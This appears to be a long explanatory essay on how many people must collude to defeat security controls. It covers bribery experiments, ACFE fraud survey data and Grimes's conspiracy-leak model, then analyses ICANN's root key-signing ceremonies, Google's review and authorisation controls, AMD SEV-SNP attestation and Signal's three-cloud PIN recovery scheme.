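Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested dual control, also called the *four-eyes principle*, on 192 participants in Munich. They played a game about bribery, though the instructions never mentioned bribes. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units, each worth five cents, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders.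 If the official kept the bribe and did nothing, outsiders lost only 4 units.

In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two officials voted separately. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange text messages. If they could not agree after that, the computer chose the honest option, so a favour needed both officials' votes.

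Lone officials accepted the bribe and did the favour in 25% of rounds. In pairs, both officials had to agree. If each had decided independently with the same 25% chance, both would have agreed in about 6% of rounds. Pairs instead did the favour more often than lone officials, in 47% of rounds when each received the full bribe and in 42% when they had to split it.

Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at working out what would be profitable in the long run. An official who does a favour loses 4 units immediately and gains only if the briber comes back with another offer. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, so a reliable official could expect more bribes. In the officials' messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for the people who would lose money. Pairs did favours for small bribes slightly less often than lone officials, but were considerably more willing when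 the offer exceeded 5 units.

The pairs aren't necessarily less honest than the lone officials. When a lone official takes the bribe and does nothing, he has cheated the briber, but the experiment counts the round as a failure of corruption. Some of the gap between 25% and 47% may therefore come from pairs keeping their word to the briber more often. That is still a problem for anyone guarding secrets, because a thief needs accomplices who do what they promised.

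The sample included only 28 pairs of officials, and a similar experiment had a different result. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering the bribe. It made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when players repeated the game. Needing a second person can either help or hurt, even in similar games, and there are too few experiments to tell which is more common.

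Schikora notes that anti-corruption guidelines often recommend staff rotation alongside the four-eyes principle. Rotation resembles the random selection of participants that Clark and Wilson proposed, and in this game it would work by removing the prospect of future bribes. One version of the experiment with lone officials is a weak test of rotation. Each briber dealt with two officials instead of one, so each pair did business five times rather than ten. Favours still went through 25% of the time. Under a stricter rotation, in which nobody met the same partner twice, an official would gain nothing by keeping a promise.

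Someone whose role is to expose wrongdoing seems to help more reliably. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues ran a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries (*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, 2026). Bribery fell substantially when a "Monitor" was present, because participants expected the Monitor to expose them. By contrast, Schikora's second official could veto a bribe but had also been offered a share of it.

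### What small stakes and students cannot show

*Collaborative Dishonesty*, a review by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), provides much more evidence, pooling 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task. It found that people cheated together more when the financial incentives were high, when nobody else suffered for it, and when they were in a laboratory rather than in the field. All three results matter for interpreting the dice game, which was played in a laboratory and where the only loser was the research budget. The effect of incentives also suggests caution about the finding that British students cheated no more for double pay.

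An average over such different tasks would mean little. In the Data Colada blog post *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) make this objection to another review of dishonesty experiments. They argue that even two coin-flipping games can differ too much for their average to be informative. Comparisons within a single experiment, where only one rule changes, are easier to interpret.

None of these games involves a serious risk. The dice players could win at most €6 in the main game and could not be caught. Schikora's participants took home about €14 on average. No participant could lose a job or go to prison, and a student who would falsely report a six for a stranger might refuse to falsify an invoice for one. Participants also didn't have to arrange the collusion, because the experimenter supplied the partner and the opportunity, whereas a real thief has to find a suitable accomplice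 and suggest the theft.

However, unlike these students, real colleagues may have known each other for years, owe each other favours, or need money badly. Experiments with players who met for less than an hour may therefore understate how readily friends would collude. The participants' age and occupation are probably a smaller problem than the stakes. In one experiment, schoolchildren rolled dice behind a barrier and won stickers for each star they reported. They too were *More Likely to Cheat When They Benefit Together*, as the paper's title puts it.

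### What fraud investigators find

In records of real fraud, by contrast, the money and the penalties are real, but nobody controls who takes part. The largest collection comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body of fraud investigators, which has surveyed its members since 1996. For the ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members described 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, in 143 countries and territories. The investigations took place between January 2024 and September 2025.

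Half of these frauds involved more than one person:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | A quarter of cases lost less than | Median loss | A quarter of cases lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

Groups of three or more made up 31% of cases. Frauds by two people were about a third as common as frauds by one, and if each further accomplice had been an equal obstacle, groups of three or more would have made up only about 10%. Perhaps a third or fourth accomplice is easier to recruit than the second, as the dice players' readiness to follow a partner would suggest. Or perhaps large groups are more likely to be caught, since more people can give them away.

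The median fraud by two people works out to $62,500 per person, slightly more than a lone thief takes. ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. But groups may also form around bigger opportunities or include more senior people. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000, against $50,000 for an ordinary employee.

About half of the accomplices came from outside the organisation. Other employees made up 48%, vendors 29% and customers 11%. The median loss was $200,000 when another employee took part, $240,000 when a vendor did and $372,000 when a customer did. A company that considers only its own staff as possible conspirators will miss many of the most likely accomplices. In the purchasing example, the supplier who sends the false invoice has as much to gain as the manager who approves it.

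The table does not show how many people a fraud needs. More than half of the frauds in the survey happened because the organisation lacked controls or someone overrode existing ones. Where an organisation had not divided duties, three people may have carried out a theft that any one of them could have managed alone.

The high share of group frauds also doesn't show that separation of duties fails, because good separation mainly prevents frauds by lone employees and so raises the groups' share of those that remain. Suppose that a set of companies without separation suffers 80 frauds a year by lone employees and 20 by groups. The companies then divide duties well enough to prevent 70 of the lone frauds, while the 20 group frauds continue. The groups' share rises from 20% to 67%, even though the number of frauds has fallen by 70% and nobody has become more willing to collude.

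The survey also misses undetected frauds, and ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent all fraud. Companies may be less inclined to call in an investigator when a cashier has taken a few hundred dollars than when a department has taken a million, which would bias the figures towards large groups. A group that controls all the relevant records may never appear in the data. Because the survey contains no honest employees, it can't be used to estimate what fraction of people would join a fraud if asked.

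### How long a group can keep a secret

Conspirators also have to keep their plan secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how long groups of different sizes could do so. He was examining claims such as that the moon landings were faked, but designers rely on a similar argument when they try to make betrayal require an implausible number of people.

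Grimes supposes that each of N conspirators has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose everyone. For a group of constant size, the chance L of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them talks, which serves as the yearly leak rate in the formula.

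Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as conspirators and assumed six years to exposure, which gave a p of about 4 in a million. Tuskegee gave almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 245 in a million, about sixty times as high.

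Take a conspiracy of 1,000 people that has to last ten years. With the PRISM figure, the chance that somebody talks in a given year is about 0.00408, so

L = 1 − e^(−10 × 0.00408) ≈ 0.04,

or 4%. With the FBI figure, the yearly chance is about 0.217 and L comes to 89%. The same thousand people are either fairly safe or almost certain to be exposed, depending on which scandal supplies the estimate. Grimes used the lower figure throughout, to be generous to the conspirators, and calculated that at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure.

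Separation of duties rarely requires anywhere near a thousand people. For three conspirators over ten years, the formula gives about a 0.01% chance of exposure with the PRISM figure and 0.7% with the FBI figure. For ten conspirators, the FBI figure gives 2.4%. If Grimes is right, large conspiracies collapse, but groups as small as those in a company's approval process could keep quiet indefinitely.

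Within days of publication, Robbins called the research flawed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, and a thread in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) discusses a "basic mathematical flaw". The mistake arose where Grimes applied his formula to groups that shrink as their members die. His graph showed the chance of exposure rising for 29 years and then falling, which is impossible because a leaked secret stays leaked after the person who leaked it dies. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes added up the risk year by year instead, which removed the fall. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

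The corrected formula still gives odd results for very large groups. It caps the yearly rate of leaks at one, however many people know the secret, so the chance of exposure in the first year cannot exceed 63%. This is why Grimes estimates similar times until exposure is 95% likely for 411,000 people faking the moon landings (about 3.7 years) and 714,000 suppressing a cure for cancer (about 3.2 years). The cap makes no practical difference for a few dozen conspirators.

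A deeper problem is that Grimes could only study secrets that got out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that are still secret, so nobody knows what fraction of them fail. An estimate based on exposed cases will tend to overstate how often people talk. Grimes recognised this but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. For example, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about PRISM, and if only 300 had known, p would be a hundred times higher. The two errors push in opposite directions, but nobody can say which is larger without knowing how many secrets survive.

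The model also assumes that a leak ends the conspiracy, although people don't always listen to the person who leaks. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic problems, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. Hagen adds that organisations can divide a secret so that any one leak reveals little, and that some people keep secrets for a living.

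He also argues that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. This may be the most important objection for data theft, because thieves copying a hospital's records need to stay quiet only until they finish. At the FBI rate, a ten-person conspiracy that needs a week has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of leaking in that time. A designer therefore has to rely on the conspiracy failing to form, and Grimes's model does not cover recruitment.

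### How many people is too many

Conspiracies seem to be exposed more easily in the fraud records than in the laboratory. In the dice game, most people joined in at once with a partner they had just been paired with. In ACFE's survey, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The dice players had no one to tip off and no proof that a partner was lying, whereas an office worker who sees a delivery note for goods that never arrived has proof and someone to tell, and may not have been offered a share.

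The experiments and fraud records also differ on harm. Groups in experiments cheat less when a third party suffers, yet real groups of three or more took a median of $324,000 from their employers. Harm to a company may be easier to ignore, or the people who would have objected to it may not have joined. We can't tell which from the records, because they include only the people who joined.

For people, "implausibly large" has to mean more than two or three. In a single survey, ACFE's members reported losses for 631 frauds with at least three perpetrators. A conspiracy that needed thousands of people to keep quiet for years would be much less plausible, but no ordinary approval process can require that many. Three colleagues who share an office and a bonus are also much more plausible conspirators than three strangers at different companies who earn fixed salaries and have nothing to sell one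 another, though no experiment or survey described here has measured the difference.

An organisation can also give accomplices a reason to report each other. Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in a fraud if they come forward. Anyone a thief recruits could then escape punishment by reporting the rest, so each additional accomplice increases the thief's risk.

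## Systems in use that require several people to act together

ICANN and Google have published enough about their controls for outsiders to estimate how many people would have to collude to betray them. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, guards a signing key that it normally uses four times a year. Google has to control thousands of engineers who change its programs every day.

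### The key that signs the internet's root

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a file that directs computers to the servers for .org, .com and every other ending. Someone who forged its entries could send people to impostor servers. Operators therefore sign their records, and software follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a root key that it already trusts.

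The root has two kinds of key. Verisign, which maintains the root zone file, signs it every day with a working key. ICANN holds the *key-signing key* (KSK), which signs the list of valid working keys. An ICANN affiliate looks after the KSK as part of ICANN's work on the root, known as IANA, and follows IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. A month or two before each signing ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares a file containing the public keys to be signed. On the day, the participants have to get past three barriers:

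1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open a safe each. One safe contains the security modules, and the other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate them.
3. Three of the site's seven *crypto officers*, who are volunteers from outside ICANN, unlock their deposit boxes with keys they have brought with them and take out their cards.

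The three cards activate a module. Each card has a PIN, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 on every card, so anyone who has the cards can use them.

Staff carry Verisign's file to the signing computer on removable media, because nothing in the signing system may connect to a network. They also check the file's digital fingerprint with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. The module then signs nine lists of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so that it overlaps with the next.

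A typical ceremony took about four hours, according to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014). Verisign's representatives and an outside auditor attended, three cameras recorded the proceedings, and ICANN broadcast them online. ICANN has now held more than sixty ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* records one in El Segundo in August 2026.

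The fourteen crypto officers come from thirteen countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may become one. In 2014 they received no pay and covered their own travel. ICANN asked the public whether reimbursing them would make them less independent. Before the first ceremony in 2010, ICANN withheld the officers' names to reduce the chance that anyone would pressure them, which started what the Internet Governance Project's *The Magnificent Seven* (2010) called a "roaring debate". ICANN now publishes the names, which lets the public judge the officers' independence but also makes it easier for anyone who wants to threaten them to identify them.

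Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can recover the key together. They keep their shares in tamper-evident bags in different parts of the world, and once a year each must prove that they still have their share.

### Checking the one-in-a-million estimate

IANA says reaching and activating a module takes at least seven people in four roles. It designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming 5% of trusted people are dishonest, a figure for which it gives no evidence.

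The arithmetic works for the normal route. Suppose one administrator and one witness serve a site, each with a 5% chance of being dishonest. Either of two controllers can open each safe, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is 0.376%. If everyone is independent, the chance of finding a full set of conspirators is

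0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.00376 ≈ 0.00000009,

or about one in 11 million. The result depends on how many people can fill each role. If any of four administrators and any of four witnesses could serve, it would rise to about one in 800,000, which is slightly over the limit.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also gives staff an easier way to sign. If the crypto officers can't attend and the current signatures are about to expire, staff may film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes and sign without the officers. The PIN is public, so they need only the cards inside.

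| Route to the key | People who must collude | Chance of finding them, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ceremony | Administrator, witness, two safe controllers, three crypto officers | 1 in 11 million |
| Restoring a backup | Administrator, witness, one safe controller, five recovery-share holders | 1 in 680 million |
| Drilling the deposit boxes | Administrator, witness, two safe controllers | 1 in 42,000 |

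The drilling route needs four conspirators instead of seven, and such a group is about 24 times as likely to exist as the designers' limit allows. They would also need a locksmith, who might honestly believe there was an emergency. The official procedure requires management's consent, but drilling is physically possible without it. The four would have trouble hiding the theft because the officers would find the damaged boxes, so the officers protect better against a secret betrayal than an open one.

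In a passage quoted by the Internet Society, Ólafur Guðmundsson, one of the crypto officers, described the estimate as the chance that conspirators "could compromise the root-signing key". That is broader than IANA's own claim, which covers only the combinations of people that IANA lists.

The estimate also assumes that people become dishonest independently, although the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for ICANN or its affiliate. Suppose a tenth of their 5% risk comes from a common cause that corrupts all the staff at once. Even if the officers remain independent, the chance of finding seven conspirators rises from one in 11 million to about one in 53,000. As with the hospital's approvers earlier, adding another employee would barely change that chance.

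A forger who can misuse Verisign's working key can sign a false entry in the root zone without ICANN's key. IANA bars anyone with a role in controlling one key from having a role in controlling the other, but a forger needs only one of them. The number of people needed to forge an entry is therefore the lower of ICANN's and Verisign's thresholds, and ICANN's rule of seven does not set Verisign's. Verisign replaces its working key every quarter, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. The forger would still have to get the false entry to the victims' computers.

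### The ceremonies of 2020

For ten years ICANN kept the day after each ceremony free in case of trouble, and according to ICANN (2020), it never needed that day. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that on 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff doing maintenance in El Segundo had found a fault in a safe. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, The Register (2020) reported. The ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The delay did no harm, because ICANN schedules every ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers.

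The pandemic caused a larger change in April. ICANN moved the next ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and allowed only the minimum staff into the room. Four crypto officers sent in their deposit-box keys, and staff acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). In LACNIC's *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key*, one officer recalls receiving a courier envelope for his key and checking a sheet of numbers over Zoom.

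The plan kept the internet's names working, but it gave the officers' keys to the organisation they were supposed to check. For that ceremony, the people in the room could have compromised the key without corrupting an outsider or drilling open a box, because they no longer needed three independent officers to agree. They would still have had to do it on camera or find another time.

To avoid repeating this every quarter, the staff signed nine months of key lists instead of three, and did so again in February 2021. Signatures made that far in advance are a new secret to guard, and the current rules require ICANN to lock them up and release them to Verisign only as they come due.

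### Two engineers for every change at Google

Google's problem is harder because its programs have to read private data constantly. A mail server must open messages to search them and filter spam. An engineer who can change that server's program can make it copy anyone's mail, even without permission to read it.

Google requires a second engineer to review changes to its code. Code review is mainly meant to catch mistakes, but it also means that an engineer who wants to insert a spying function has to deceive or recruit a colleague. An engineer could otherwise avoid review by running a private version of the program, so when a program starts, Google also checks that it was built from reviewed code.

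Google's white paper *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check on programs submitted to Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres. After a reviewer approves a change, a central service builds the program and produces a signed record of the source code it used. When someone asks Borg to run the program, an authorisation service compares that record with a policy for the job. The policy can require that the code came from the reviewed repository and that the central service built it, in which case a program built on an engineer's own laptop would fail the check.

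Google can set a policy to block a program that fails the check or just record the failure. Only blocking prevents a lone engineer from running unreviewed code. *Introducing SLSA* (Lewandowski and Lodato, 2021) announced a public framework based on the system. It stated that Google had used the system for more than eight years and required it for all production workloads.

Code review nominally requires two conspirators, the author and the reviewer, but a skilled author may need no accomplice. A flaw that leaks data can look like an ordinary mistake, and a busy reviewer may approve it in good faith. Any count of the conspirators needed must also consider who can alter the build service, the review records or the policies.

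### Approving commands

Engineers also need to act directly on running systems, for example to restart a server or repair a damaged account. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues at Google, describes *multi-party authorisation* for such cases. An engineer requests an action, and a second person must approve it before the system carries it out. Google can enforce this with a *safe proxy*, a program that stands between engineers and the servers. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which checks it against the rules, gets any approval it needs, logs the request and then runs the command.

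Adkins and colleagues recognise that an approver may find it hard to say no. The request may come from a manager, or from a senior engineer during an outage, and the approver may know too little about the task to judge it. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team after approving it. This is easier than refusing a superior to their face, but it comes too late to stop an engineer who wanted to copy data.

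They also address the common cause seen in the earlier payment fraud, where one attack can take over both people's office computers. Their remedy is *three-factor authorisation*, which requires further confirmation from a separate, hardened device such as a phone. This helps against an attacker who controls the office computers but not against a dishonest employee who holds both devices, so a company worried about both needs a second person as well as a second device.

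### Emergency access

Any of these controls can fail during an outage. If the approval service is down, nobody can approve the command that would repair it. Companies therefore provide *breakglass* access, named after the glass panel over a fire alarm, which lets someone bypass normal authorisation in an emergency.

Adkins and colleagues recommend restricting this power to a small group, mainly the engineers responsible for keeping services running, and reviewing every use of it. For some systems, they suggest allowing its use only from particular secured rooms. They also advise testing it regularly, since an untested emergency route may not work when it is needed.

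If one on-call engineer can use emergency ("breakglass") access to read user data, the collusion threshold is one, even if every ordinary command requires two people. The book doesn't specify how many people at Google have such access or what each can reach, so an outsider can't calculate the company's threshold. Logging emergency access may deter the engineer from misusing it but can't undo a leak.

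A dishonest engineer who can crash a service may also be able to cause the outage that justifies emergency access. That access would be safer if it permitted only repairs that can't wait. Restarting a server rarely requires reading anyone's mail, so a company can let one person restart servers at any hour and still require two people to read mail. ICANN's emergency drilling procedure gives staff full use of the key, but it requires at least four of them and leaves a visible hole in a box.

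### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check the root's published signatures against its public key, watch the ceremonies, and compare them with the scripts that ICANN posts. But a recording cannot show that no other copy of the key exists, or what happened in the building between ceremonies. On both points, the public relies on ICANN's logs and on an accounting firm that ICANN pays to examine its operations every year. Viewers also have to trust the signing computer's software, because an altered program could make the module produce an extra signature while seven honest people watched. IANA therefore requires outsiders to review the critical code.

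Google's users can check much less. They can't see who reviewed a change to the mail server, which policies block unreviewed programs or how often someone overrides those policies in an emergency. Outside auditors examine some of Google's controls, but the detailed account of how those controls work comes from Google. The public framework that grew out of Google's system can help people check where published software came from, but not which program is handling their mail in a Google data centre.

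### Orders from an employer or a court

Google's reviewers and approvers all answer to the same management. If executives decide to read a user's messages, they can tell one engineer to write the program and another to approve it, and both can do so while following the procedure. Either engineer might refuse, resign or go to the press, and that risk would make some managers hesitate. But the software checks only that two authorised people agreed, so it cannot stop an order from executives if both engineers obey.

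Google hands over user data in response to valid legal demands, such as court orders, and regularly publishes counts of the requests it receives. Complying with a court order doesn't require any employee to be dishonest, and requiring ten employees to approve each disclosure would not change the company's legal obligation.

ICANN's outside officers make some difference here, because an employer can't dismiss them and a single court would struggle to compel people in thirteen countries. But both sites are in the United States, and the four staff can drill open the boxes. IANA's rules also allow it to disclose confidential information, including private keys, when it believes in good faith that a legal process requires disclosure. A court would more easily obtain a signature than the key itself, which leaves the modules only in encrypted form.

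The officers could still warn the public, and network operators choose which root key their software trusts. If the operators lost confidence in ICANN's key, they could stop using it, though agreeing on a replacement would be difficult. Google's users have no equivalent protection for data that Google can read, because a warning comes too late once the company has handed over a message. To prevent such a disclosure, someone outside Google has to control something that Google needs in order to read the data.

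## Systems in use that spread trust across hardware suppliers and cloud companies

Renting computers from a cloud company brings in an outside party that usually has more power over the data than the customer's own staff. The cloud company runs each customer's programs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, and a program called the *hypervisor* shares the real hardware among the virtual machines. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in the virtual machines' memory. Even if the hospital from the earlier example required ten employees to approve every look at a medical record, a cloud administrator who controlled the hypervisor could copy the record while a doctor had it open.

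Cloud companies use background checks, access audits and divided networks to limit what their staff may do. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that these controls are administrative. The machine still lets the hypervisor read everything. Customers have to take the company's word that it enforces the controls, and the controls don't bind the maker of the processor.

Engineers have tried to change this by building processors that shut out the cloud operator, or by splitting a secret among several suppliers so that no single one can read it. The messaging app Signal combined the two methods.

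### How an enclave shuts out the operator

Intel sells two kinds of enclave, SGX and TDX, Amazon has one called Nitro, and AMD's is SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine. An AMD server chip contains a small separate computer, the Secure Processor, which creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine. The chip encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but it can read only encrypted data and cannot obtain the key.

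Encryption alone would not stop every attack by the operator. If a program locks an account after ten wrong guesses at a PIN, for example, an operator who can't read the memory could still save an encrypted copy of it after the first guess and restore that copy after the ninth, which would set the count back to one. The AMD chip therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and checks it whenever software uses the page.

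No enclave can stop the operator from switching the machine off. The operator can also watch how long the program takes and when it pauses, which sometimes reveals something about the data.

### Attestation and the maker's signature

Without attestation, a dishonest operator could run the customer's program on an unprotected machine and claim otherwise. On AMD's chips, attestation works as follows:

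1. When the virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor computes a *measurement*, a short fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The virtual machine asks the Secure Processor for a report, which contains the measurement, the machine's settings and the version of the chip's own built-in software, its *firmware*.
3. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret fixed in that particular chip.
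4. The customer obtains certificates from AMD that link the chip's key to AMD's root key, and uses them to check the signature.
5. The customer compares the measurement with that of the software they meant to run. If the two match, they send the virtual machine the key to their data.

A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the hospital's own engineers built a spying function into the program, the measurement would still match.

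This procedure depends entirely on AMD's signature. Customers have to trust that AMD put no back door in the chip, that it keeps its root key secret, that its firmware has no exploitable flaws and that it issues genuine certificates. SEV-SNP therefore "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", as Asad and colleagues put it. They consider this a much smaller risk than trusting everyone at the cloud company, which is probably right for one customer. But AMD's signature protects many customers at once, so a thief has far more to gain from forging it.

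AMD planned for flaws in its firmware. The chip passes its secret repeatedly through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Newer firmware gets the result of fewer rounds. In simplified form, version 10 gets the result of 245 rounds and version 11 the result of 244. A thief who breaks into version 10 would have to reverse a round to sign as version 11, so customers who insist on version 11 should be safe.

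This works only while the original secret stays hidden. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They used a flaw that AMD had listed without details in a 2021 bulletin to run their own code on the Secure Processor. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's security-critical fuses against reading but not properly against writing, which gave them two ways to recover the secret. Someone who has it can sign reports that falsely show any firmware version, including the latest.

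The attacker needs full control of a Milan server, but not necessarily the one that holds the victim's data. Any customer who accepts all genuine chips of that type will accept a report signed with a secret taken from any one of them. The cloud administrator in the hospital's archive needed the chip maker's help to fake an attestation, but on Milan processors the administrator could do it alone.

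### Three clouds and a PIN

Signal had to let people recover their accounts after losing their phones. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes its solution, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which Signal engineers designed with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Signal stores an encrypted backup but isn't supposed to be able to read it. Signal intended SVR3 to protect account settings, contact lists and group memberships.

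The user unlocks the backup with a PIN. A computer could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs almost instantly if guesses were unlimited, so someone has to count them and block further attempts after a few. Whoever does the counting could cheat, so Apple, Google and WhatsApp use secure hardware for it in their own recovery systems. But each relies on a single type of hardware, so one flaw could expose many users.

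Signal rents machines from three cloud companies and uses a different enclave at each: Intel SGX in Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud and Nitro in Amazon Web Services (AWS). Connell and colleagues chose this over sharing the job among several organisations because reliable and trustworthy partners are hard to find and expensive. They call each combination of enclave and cloud a *trust domain*. Recovering a secret requires all three domains, so SVR3 is a 3-of-3 scheme.

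Each domain creates a random key for the user. The phone and the server then do a calculation that combines the PIN with this key, without either side showing the other what it holds. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose the phone turns the PIN into the number 4, and the server's key is 5:

- The phone picks a random number, 3, and sends 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
- The server raises 18 to the power of its key. 18⁵ leaves 3, which it sends back.
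- The phone raises 3 to the fourth power and gets 81, which leaves 12.

The result, 12, is the remainder when 4⁵ is divided by 23, so the phone has the PIN's number, 4, raised to the power of the server's key, 5. Taking the fourth power undid the phone's random 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, and the remainders of the powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps, so the twelfth power leaves the same remainder as the first. The server saw only 18, which any other PIN could also have produced with a different random number. With the very large numbers in the real system, nobody can work backwards from the results to the server's key.

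The phone does this with all three domains and needs all three results to recover the secret. Each domain deletes the user's key after a fixed number of uses. The servers get no information about whether a guess was right, so they count every use toward this limit. The phone can renew the allowance.

An attacker who controls two domains can do their part of the calculation as often as he likes, but he still needs the third domain for every guess, and it stops answering after u guesses. If u were 10 and the user had picked a four-digit PIN at random, the attacker would have a 0.1% chance of guessing it. In a 2-of-3 version, an attacker who controlled one domain could make u guesses with each of the other two, or 2u in all. He would need to break into only two domains in total to remove the limit completely.

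As in any 3-of-3 scheme, recovery needs all three domains, so a user can't recover a secret while one is down. Signal accepts this, and writes in its software notes that it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Most users would lose nothing, because their phones keep a copy of the secret and can make a new backup. But someone who lost a phone shortly before a domain failed could lose the secret.

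### Seven copies of each counter

Signal planned to run seven servers in different places within each cloud, because the user keys and counters exist only in the enclaves' memory and a single server would lose them in a crash. But with several copies, a cloud company could try to cheat by restoring one server's memory to an earlier state, as in the example of the ten guesses, and getting the other servers to accept the old count.

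To guard against an attacker who turns servers back to an earlier state, Signal requires five of the seven servers to agree before a guess counts. Any two groups of five share at least three servers, so if the attacker has turned back only two, any new group of five includes at least one server that still has a record of the latest guess and will not agree. The attacker has to turn back three at once. The system also keeps running if two servers crash.

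The seven servers protect the counter, but they don't make the keys harder to read. Each server holds a full copy of the users' keys for its domain, so an attacker who can see inside one enclave doesn't need the other six. All seven also use the same kind of enclave, run the same software and stand in the same company's buildings, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. The protection against theft comes from having three domains.

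Splitting trust among three of the world's largest cloud companies is cheap for a secret as small as a key. Connell and colleagues put the cost at $0.0025 per user per year, based on a test system for 10 million users that costs $2,110 a month. At published prices, the full system of 21 servers would cost $37,663 a month and serve more than 500 million users, or $0.0009 each per year. These figures cover machine rental but not engineers' time. Storing a key takes 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one takes about as long.

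### How long an attacker has

SVR3's security depends on a time limit as well as on the number of domains. An enclave flaw usually lasts until someone discovers it and the operator replaces the affected machines. Connell and colleagues assumed that an attacker is unlikely to find usable flaws in all three domains in the same period. The conference version of their paper defines that period as the time needed to notice a flaw and replace the enclaves, while the longer version defines it as the time between *rekeys*, when the user's phone creates new keys and the servers delete the old ones.

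The second definition is safer because an attacker who has copied keys from a machine still has them after the machine is replaced. The attacker can then wait for a flaw in the next domain, just as a thief can save up shares in Shamir's scheme until their holders change them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a usable flaw appears in each type of enclave once every two years, independently of the others. If a flaw helps an attacker for only three months, each domain is exposed an eighth of the time, and all three are exposed together 1/512 of the time. But if users rekey once a year, stolen keys stay useful for a year, so each domain is exposed half the time, and all three together an eighth of the time.

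When Connell and colleagues wrote, users had to re-enter their PIN to rekey, though Signal planned to remove this requirement. If a user ignored the prompts for years, an attacker could have years to collect the three keys. New server software is also slow to introduce. The servers don't pass keys to a different version of their software, in case an administrator has tampered with it, so each phone has to move its own secret. A new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and the old servers have to keep running until then. Fixes to the processors are quicker, because Signal can add patched machines running the same software and then switch off the old ones.

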